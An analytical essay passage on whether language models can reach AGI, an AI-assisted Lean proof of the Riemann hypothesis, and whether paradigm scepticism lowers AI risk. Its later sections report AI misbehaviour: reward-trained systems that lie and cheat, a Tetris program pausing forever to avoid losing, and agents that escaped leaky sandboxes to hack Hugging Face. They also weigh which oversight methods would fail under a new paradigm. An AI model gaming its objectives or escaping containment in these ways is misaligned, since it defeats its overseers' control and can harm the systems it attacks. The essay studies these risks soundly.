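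Even when Marcus and Bengio both mean the wide class, they still disagree. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) quotes a bet that Bengio made after the debate. Bengio expected variants of deep learning to achieve "symbolic-like computation" by very different means from old-fashioned symbolic AI, and to have human-like limits, such as coping with only a few levels of recursion. Most people lose track, for example, in "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", where one clause sits inside another. A conventional program that keeps a list of unfinished clauses could handle fifty levels as easily as two.

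Marcus bet that any robust system would have some mechanism for variable binding, which means attaching a value to a placeholder, as when x stands for 3. He was sympathetic to Bengio's new architectures but thought "stronger medicine may be needed".

Marcus also described how he could lose. Suppose a neural network succeeds and researchers work out how it operates. If some of its parts turn out to do the job of variables and bindings, Marcus would count that as a victory for both neural networks and symbols. If none do, he would count it as a defeat for symbols. The test is fair but difficult to carry out. It also means that a gradient-trained network could reach AGI without any hand-written symbolic component, and both men might win their bets.

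This also helps explain how they could agree on hybrids. Marcus reports that in the debate Bengio talked about networks that could pass variables by name, a standard technique in some programming languages. Yet in his 2022 essay on deep learning, Marcus says Bengio "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation" in the same debate. Both reports can be true if Bengio wanted a network to achieve what symbol manipulation achieves without the usual symbolic machinery.

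### Whether symbols have to be built in

LeCun is a clearer case of a defender changing his claim. In 2022, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning replied to Marcus in Noema that "everyone working in DL agrees that symbolic manipulation is a necessary feature" of human-like AI.

Marcus replied that this walked back decades of history. In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had argued in *Nature* that AI should replace rule-based manipulation of symbols with "operations on large vectors". In 2018, LeCun had dismissed Marcus's defence of symbols as "mostly wrong". The 2015 statement could be compatible with the 2022 essay if networks manipulate symbols through operations on vectors. The 2018 statement is harder to reconcile with it. Marcus also cites Hinton's 2020 remark that deep learning would "be able to do everything", but that isn't evidence of whether LeCun changed his mind.

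LeCun defended gradient-trained networks throughout, but he first claimed that they made symbols unnecessary and later that they could learn symbols. The later claim is more plausible, but a network that learns to use symbols would have been evidence against the earlier one.

LeCun and Browning also used "hybrid" more narrowly than Marcus did. They described his proposal as a hard-coded symbolic module on top of a neural network. Marcus objected that a system that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid, because the word describes how a finished system works, not how it was made. He also said he had never denied that symbol manipulation might be learnable.

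With the wording settled, they still disagreed about how much a designer should build in, and this was a real dispute. Marcus wanted to use as much existing knowledge as possible, whereas LeCun wanted his systems to work out as much as possible for themselves. Marcus offered three kinds of evidence:

- Minerva, a language model from 2022, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers despite its enormous training set.
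- Seven-month-old infants who had heard patterns such as "la ta ta" recognised the same pattern in entirely new syllables.
- LeCun's own best-known design, the convolutional network, applies the same small detector at every position in an image. This built-in assumption lets it learn from fewer examples.

The infant experiment shows that the ability appears early, but infants can learn a lot in seven months, and Marcus accepts that such results don't prove the ability is innate. The Minerva example is out of date, because later models can do much longer calculations by writing out the steps. GPT-6 Astra also invented its own notation for unfamiliar games. These results support LeCun and Browning's view that a network can learn to use symbols.

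The convolutional network is Marcus's best example, because it shows that a network may learn something much faster with built-in structure even if it could learn the same thing without it. Jiayuan Mao's hybrid also supports this, as it needed a tenth as many examples as a pure network to answer questions about scenes. But LeCun's designs contain plenty of built-in structure too. As Marcus points out, LeCun's 2022 plan for an intelligent agent has six built-in modules, one of which has a hard-wired component that measures discomfort. Marcus and LeCun are therefore arguing about which components to build in, and experiments can settle that one component at a time.

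### Olympiad problems and dirty dishes

In their debate, LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, were talking about roughly the same systems but different tasks. The Decoder reported the debate after LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta.

Brown defended next-token prediction at scale. He compared it to evolution, in which the simple rule of leaving as many offspring as possible produced very complex organisms. As evidence, he said current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that studies of their internal circuits suggest they have developed pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign of progress levelling off.

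LeCun also criticised next-token prediction, but he argued that it fails in the physical world. He said that a dictionary has a finite number of words, whereas the possible futures of a video are "basically an infinite list". He pointed out that no robot can clear the dinner table or fill the dishwasher.

The Olympiad results refute the claim that a next-token predictor can't solve new mathematical problems, but LeCun's case did not depend on that claim. The lack of robots he points to doesn't show that language models will stop improving at mathematics. Brown's analogy with evolution doesn't favour token prediction over JEPA, which also minimises a simple prediction error. If simple goals can produce complex abilities, JEPA's goal could produce them too.

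LeCun's argument about the infinite list is weaker than it sounds. The number of possible texts is also astronomical, but a language model doesn't have to list them, because it writes one token at a time. A network could also predict an image one number at a time, since a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values. For a continuous quantity, such as the position of a ball, a network can predict the centre and width of a bell curve. The better objection is that such a network is inefficient, because it uses much of its computation on details that don't matter.

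LeCun then turned from the prediction method to the training data. He compared the text that a language model is trained on with the visual data that reaches a child by the age of four. This comparison supports his objection to learning from text alone, but not his objection to discrete prediction. If a transformer learned to load a dishwasher by predicting tokens of visual data, LeCun would have been right about the data but wrong about the prediction method.

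If Brown's forecast of continued progress extends to robots, the two men disagree about something testable. They could give a token predictor and a JEPA the same video, robot data and amount of computation, and compare how well each plans. Neither the Olympiad results nor the lack of household robots settles that question. Both men expect the better planner to be a gradient-trained network.

The Decoder adds that LeCun's scepticism mirrors arguments Marcus has made for over a decade. It mentions that they favour different remedies, but a reader could easily think they are making the same argument. Both agree that making current models larger is not enough. However, if a JEPA succeeded without built-in symbols, that would support LeCun's position and weaken Marcus's.

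### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If every whole number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this gap never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 here.

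The proof is a library of 17 million lines of Lean that directly depends only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a statement experts had already vetted, and several separately written programs accepted every step. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest on only three standard axioms.

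Scott Aaronson's 2026 headline *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* used "stochastic parrots" ironically. The term dates from 2021 and implies that language models string words together by probability without understanding what they mean. Many readers took the headline literally and scolded Aaronson for belittling models that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, although he was also making the point that the term didn't suit such models.

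The term combines two claims. The first is that a language model can only repeat or reshuffle what people have written. The proof refutes this in any sense that would rule out new mathematics. The second is that the model doesn't know what its words mean. The proof doesn't affect this second claim, which never implied that there was any particular theorem a model couldn't prove.

Two days later, Marcus (2026) responded in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to people who said AI had done it alone. He credited Alpöge's guidance, Lean and Mathlib, and wrote that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have managed it by itself. Aaronson's headline was about what a language model can contribute and Marcus's reply was about what it can do unaided, so both can be right.

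#### The mathematician's share

Alpöge's account supports part of what Marcus says. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge writes that he had Claude and himself combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided them to the right place to try the combination. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As one example of what he says were tens of such contributions, Claude suggested how long to make the chain of constructions, called theta lifts, that the argument needed.

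Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude supplied much of the mathematics. An earlier attempt also suggests that his guidance mattered. According to Anthropic, Claude had tried to tackle the hypothesis and failed, although the attempt led to a different new result. But Claude may have improved since then, and nobody has reported how the newer model does without a mathematician.

Marcus is less convincing when he plays down the content of the proof. He writes that, as far as he has heard, it introduced no new techniques or concepts. Alpöge's letter describes "simple, new, Fourier-analytic ideas", and the Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to new ideas in the proof. Marcus also calls the result "hardly elegant" because it is 250,000 pages long. That figure came from Alpöge's announcement, which gave it as the length of a written version he had decided not to release. The day after Marcus's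 post, Alpöge admitted that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. A proof of that length is still hardly elegant, but its length does not affect the Lean proof.

#### The share of Lean and Mathlib

Marcus calls Lean a "symbolic AI solving system". Lean can fill in some routine steps, but it mainly checks them. Checking was essential here because if Claude had got only one line in a million wrong, the 17-million-line proof would contain about 17 errors, and a human reader would be unlikely to find them all. Mathlib supplied definitions and known theorems, but at just over two million lines it is about an eighth of the length of the new proof, so most of the argument had to come from somewhere else.

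It is harder to say how much Lean helped Claude to find the argument, as opposed to confirming it. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same model the same guidance without the checker. The proof therefore has different consequences for different claims:

| Claim | After the proof |
|---|---|
| Language models can only repeat mathematics that people have written | refuted |
| No gradient-trained network can contribute important ideas to a major new proof | refuted |
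| No language model could have found this proof without a mathematician to guide it | untouched |
| No language model could have found it without Lean and Mathlib | untouched |
| No language model can reach AGI | untouched |

If Claude is a transformer that writes from left to right, as people generally assume, the second row applies to those narrower classes too.

Marcus was already crediting symbolic tools two years before this result, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), so he did not start doing so to explain it away. By his own standards, a language model that works with Lean is a neuro-symbolic system, and he could have claimed the proof as a success for the approach he recommends. Instead, he compares it to the 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much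 else. The comparison is poor in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model.

The label "neuro-symbolic" has the same weakness that Marcus found in Bengio's "deep learning". Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church", and both it and Bengio's definition are broad enough to include any language model that uses a proof checker or runs code. Both camps can therefore claim a success by such a system, and it doesn't show which is right unless someone compares the model's performance with and without the symbolic part.

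Towards the end of his post, Marcus also writes that current AI is not trustworthy enough for many applications and not profitable enough to justify the investment in it. Both claims may be true, but neither establishes what language models or neural networks can do, and a company can lose money even on a system that proves theorems.

#### Work that a computer can check

Marcus's most important argument is that the result may mean little for medicine, business or robotics, because formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult almost everywhere else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, sees nearly the same limit. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", but he counts improving AI itself among those things.

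Both are talking about systems like Claude with tools, so they still disagree once the levels are matched. Their disagreement depends on how much valuable work has results that a machine can score reliably. A machine can easily score a program on its speed. A treatment for a disease can also be tested, but a trial may take years, whereas a check in Lean takes hours.

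## Does scepticism about the paradigm make AI less dangerous?

People often conclude from "language models will never reach AGI" that there is little to fear from AI. This follows only if language models are harmless as long as they fall short of AGI, and whatever does reach AGI is either a long way off or safe.

Someone can be sceptical of the paradigm and still expect AI to cause a catastrophe. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses Sarah Constantin's blog post "Why I am not an AI doomer", which he thought should have had a different title. Constantin agreed that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone, and that making it value human life is difficult. She disagreed only with the claim that AGI would come soon and by scaling up language models.

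### How soon could a new paradigm arrive?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long that paradigm would take to arrive. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last.

Alexander gives only his results, but a simple formula reproduces them. Suppose we are looking at a paradigm at a random moment in its life, so that the share u of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the paradigm is a years old, its whole life is a/u years. It will last more than t further years if u is below a/(a + t), so

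$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The median wait is a, the value of t that makes this one half. At the 25th percentile, the probability of a longer wait is three quarters, so t = a/3. The first two rows of the table use Alexander's dates, and the third extends the method to neural networks as a whole.

| Advance as big as | Age in 2026 | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
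| the transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 630 years |

Alexander concludes that even someone waiting for an advance as big as deep learning should give it a 25% chance of arriving within about five years, which is roughly when people who believe in language models expect AGI anyway. He calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound", but it is a loose one, because the same formula gives a 10% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 81 years (last column).

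The results also depend heavily on the starting date. Alexander's landmarks include the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, which would put the 25th percentile at about 20 years, and chain of thought in 2024, which would put it at eight months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how big one judges the missing piece to be. The formula also predicts only when the next advance of a given size will come, and that advance might not be enough to produce AGI, just as the transformer wasn't, according to the sceptics.

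Alexander argues that even if later discoveries are harder than earlier ones, the time between advances stays roughly constant in practice because growing fields attract more researchers. He adds that AI has grown faster than any field before it. The gaps between his landmarks since 1967 have shrunk from 43 years to seven, five and two, but the recent landmarks, such as training chatbots on human ratings, are smaller advances than deep learning was.

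A new paradigm would also take time to scale up. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says that companies spent most of that time building computing power, which they now have. His reply is good for a successor that runs on the same chips and learns from existing video, but weaker for the kind of agent Sutton wants, which has to learn from its own actions and may need years of experience in the physical world.

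Alexander expects AI itself to speed up the search, but Byrnes doubts that language models will contribute much. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he classes them with helpful tools such as Google and the programming library PyTorch. He also uses the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how an idea can stay undiscovered for decades even if it turns out to be simple. In November 2026, Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude. Progress in learning algorithms is harder to check than a proof, but this result shows that a language model can help find ideas that people had missed for over a century.

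Alexander is least convincing when he predicts what would happen if language models stopped improving. He expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try the proposals they already have, and then progress to resume. He gives no reason to think any of those proposals would work. He also says leading companies won't risk new paradigms while scaling still works, which suggests that fewer people are looking for one than you would expect from the size of the field.

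### What a critique at each level is worth

The table applies this reasoning to someone who is unsure what AGI requires. The credences and the 60% in the first row are invented. In the other rows, the third column is 10/(a + 10). The fourth column uses less generous assumptions, namely that the new paradigm takes five years to develop and then has only a 50% chance of being enough for AGI.

| What AGI requires | Credence | Chance within 10 years, by Alexander's method | Chance within 10 years, less generous |
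|---|---|---|---|
| improved language models | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| an advance as big as the transformer | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| an advance as big as deep learning | 25% | 38% | 12% |
| an advance as big as neural networks | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| **Total** | 100% | 47% | 23% |

Suppose this person becomes certain that language models can't reach AGI and scales up the other three credences in proportion. The total ten-year risk falls from 47% to 43% by Alexander's method, a cut of less than a tenth, and from 23% to 14% by the less generous one, a cut of about two fifths. Someone who put all their credence in the last row would get 13% by the first method and 3% by the second.

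### LeCun's case for a controllable successor

LeCun can't take much comfort from a delay in reaching human-level AI, because he is trying to shorten it. In April 2026 he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", Brown University reports. But he told MIT Technology Review that human-level AI will come, though not in the next two years, and that his company is working on it. His optimism therefore depends on whatever succeeds language models being safe.

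LeCun argues that nobody can guarantee how a language model will respond to every prompt. He would replace it with a system that plans with a world model and chooses the action whose predicted result ŝ has the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost} = C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}) + \sum_i G_i(\hat{s})$$

C measures how far the result is from the goal, and each G is a guardrail, a fixed term that becomes large when the plan breaks a safety rule. For example, a robot carrying hot soup might have a ten-second route that passes 20 centimetres from a child and a 14-second route that stays two metres away. If C is the time in seconds and a guardrail adds 100 to any route within a metre of a person, the totals are 110 and 14, and the robot takes the 14-second route. The guardrail applies to every plan, and users can't remove it by rewording a request. This would be a real improvement on a chatbot that users can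 talk out of its rules.

However, the guardrail is applied to a prediction, so it is only as good as the world model. If the model fails to recognise the child, the guardrail doesn't stop the robot from taking the short route. The small world models that failed when a background changed colour show that this is a practical worry. Somebody also has to express each rule as a function that a computer can evaluate, which is harder for "don't deceive anyone" than for "stay a metre away from people".

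A planner searches for the plan that scores best under the rules as written, even if the rules' author never thought of it. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) mentions a program that paused Tetris indefinitely because a paused game can't be lost. More capable planners would find more such loopholes. Byrnes has also criticised LeCun's 2022 design for leaving this kind of problem unsolved, and says LeCun has not replied.

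LeCun seems untroubled by such objections. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He told her that many people in AI safety have an agenda, and attributed the fears inside AI companies to "paranoia". Even if he is right about their motives, that doesn't show his guardrails would work.

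Bengio also hopes for a safer design, but he wants nearly the opposite kind, an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. He has long been one of the researchers most worried about AI, but Goldman (2026) reports that in January he said his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". A new paradigm could therefore be safer than language models, but only if its developers also solve the safety problem.

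### Byrnes's case for a more dangerous successor

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models will never reach AGI, by which Byrnes means AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. But this makes him more worried. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 90%.

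He expects the successor to be "brain-like AGI", which would work out how to do things in the way human brains do. He thinks the brain's basic learning method must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. Algorithmically, he says, such a system would have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games by reinforcement learning, than with a language model. His forecast has three parts:

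- The new paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.
- Training a system to human level might take no more than one gaming graphics chip, or about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.
- Once the method does anything impressive, superintelligence will follow within two years, after perhaps 30 person-years of work or less.

Byrnes thinks this successor would be harder to make safe than a language model, which gets most of its abilities from imitating people and picks up much of their ordinary decency in the process. A brain-like system would get its goals from rewards. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing gets you ice cream, but it wouldn't learn to care about queues or about the man. It is also hard to design a reward that distinguishes between behaving well and not getting caught. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026),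 he argues that without new techniques such a system would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its goals.

Byrnes uses made-up probabilities of solving a hard mathematics problem to show how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. An untrained network has a chance of 10<sup>−50</sup>. Imitating text raises it to 0.1%, and later reinforcement learning raises it to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, imitation accounts for about 95% of the improvement. The 5% from reinforcement learning could still matter a great deal for safety, since a small change to a network might alter its goals while leaving most of its knowledge untouched. Byrnes says that recent reasoning models seem to lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He expects that if language models did reach AGI, they would do so through more reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would remove the reasons they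 are fairly safe now.

His argument about goals is stronger than his forecast of a sudden takeoff. He declines to defend the claim that language models can't reach AGI, partly because he fears explaining it would help people build the successor, so outsiders can't check an essential step behind his 90%. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the essays, expects weaker versions of the new paradigm to come first, running on large clusters and working together with language models. He thinks somebody with far more computing power will automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Most of the successors researchers have proposed so far reuse existing parts, which favours Greenblatt's gradual version.

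Byrnes has some hope for safety. He thinks human brains also run on rewards, yet most people care about others, so he believes a suitable reward function exists. He studies the brain to find it.

### Which safety methods would carry over?

Existing safety methods depend on different features of today's systems, so a change of paradigm could disable some and leave others intact.

| Safety method | What it needs | Where it would fail |
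|---|---|---|
| Reading the written reasoning | a model that reasons mostly in text | systems that plan in hidden states |
| Training on human ratings | a model that already behaves much as people do | agents that learn all their behaviour from rewards |
| Testing before release | a system that stays the same afterwards | systems that keep learning |
| Supervision by weaker, trusted AIs | a supervisor that can follow what the stronger AI has learned | systems that keep learning |
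| Examining internal activations | a neural network | programs without one, although people might be able to read those directly |
| Limits on giant training runs | training that requires large data centres | a successor that trains on a few chips |
| Sandboxes and access controls | good security engineering | at no particular level |

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about the first row, and it arose without any change of paradigm. Training on human ratings shows the dependence most clearly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If that model gives answer y a probability of π<sub>0</sub>(y) and raters give it a score of r(y), the ideal result of the training is

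$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is rude 90% of the time and polite 10% of the time, and raters give rudeness 0 and politeness 1. With β at 0.5, politeness rises to 45%. But an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, because the method only makes existing behaviour more or less common. A network with random weights has no useful behaviour to select, so an agent that starts from scratch needs much stronger training. Byrnes thinks that such training would lead a capable agent to exploit mistakes in the raters' scores.

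The important feature here is imitation of people, which doesn't require a transformer or left-to-right writing. A diffusion model or a Mamba model trained on the same text could start from similar behaviour. Greenblatt thinks that training on ratings, examining activations and restricting what an AI can do would all carry over to a system like MuZero. That seems right for examining activations and restricting the AI. For training on ratings, it depends on whether developers keep a large element of imitation, as he expects them to.

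Which part of the paradigm a sceptic doubts also affects which policies make sense. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that a pause in giant training runs would probably be good if language models lead to AGI, but counterproductive if AGI needs a very different algorithm, because researchers would put more effort into finding one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he adds that campaigns against language models help the people trying to replace them, who can present their work as the safe alternative. A reader replying to the 2023 essay objected that "language models" is too coarse a category. Someone who blames the training objective and someone who blames the transformer should support different measures.

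### Harm before AGI

An AI system needs only certain abilities to cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LeCun told Forlini that this and other recent incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked them to do, but the sandboxes meant to isolate them from other systems were "leaky and horribly designed".

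LeCun may well be right about the cause, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management. But blaming management doesn't make the agents harmless. LeCun also says that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity, which is a reason to expect more such incidents. Forlini reports that a safety researcher at OpenAI made the same criticism and called it one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". LeCun's guardrails would also need careful engineering, and companies that can't build a secure sandbox may not build reliable guardrails either.

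Byrnes is fairly relaxed about today's models. He told Liron that they couldn't wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves, because they struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data. Liron answered that attackers may not need anything new, since a model that can write almost any program can also write dangerous ones. Byrnes agreed that this was a separate risk and encouraged other people to work on it.

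Byrnes has also stopped saying that language models will "plateau". He points out that chess engines keep getting better without threatening to take over the world, which supports the view that a system can improve indefinitely and remain narrow. But a chess engine can't break into a company's computers, so the comparison offers little reassurance about systems that can.

### When a critique does buy time

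The case for optimism is strongest if no gradient-trained network can reach AGI, because improved language models, JEPA and most other proposed successors would then all fall short. Companies might have to replace much of their equipment and expertise, and their current spending would do little to bring AGI closer. If the missing advance is as big as neural networks were, Alexander's method gives a median wait of about 70 years. That would give governments and safety researchers far more time than they now expect to have.

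Even a confident sceptic has to allow for being wrong. Suppose someone gives the last row of the credence table 90% and divides the remaining 10% among the other rows in the same proportions as before. Their estimated chance of AGI within ten years is about 16% by Alexander's method and 6% by the less generous one. That is a large reduction, but few people would call a 6% chance negligible if they also thought AGI might kill everyone.

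Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. This is a good argument against sceptics who reject neural networks altogether, but it is weaker against those who reject only gradient descent, because brains may not learn that way. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably come from outside deep learning, but he still expects it in 5 to 25 years. So a broad critique of the paradigm implies decades of delay only if the alternative is also hard to find.

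The value of the extra time would depend on how people used it. Researchers could spend it on measures that don't depend on a particular paradigm, such as better security, or on studying likely successors, as Byrnes does with brain-like AI. He notes that people already plan 25 years ahead for climate change and retirement. If people treated the delay as a reason to stop preparing, the successor could be just as dangerous when it arrived.
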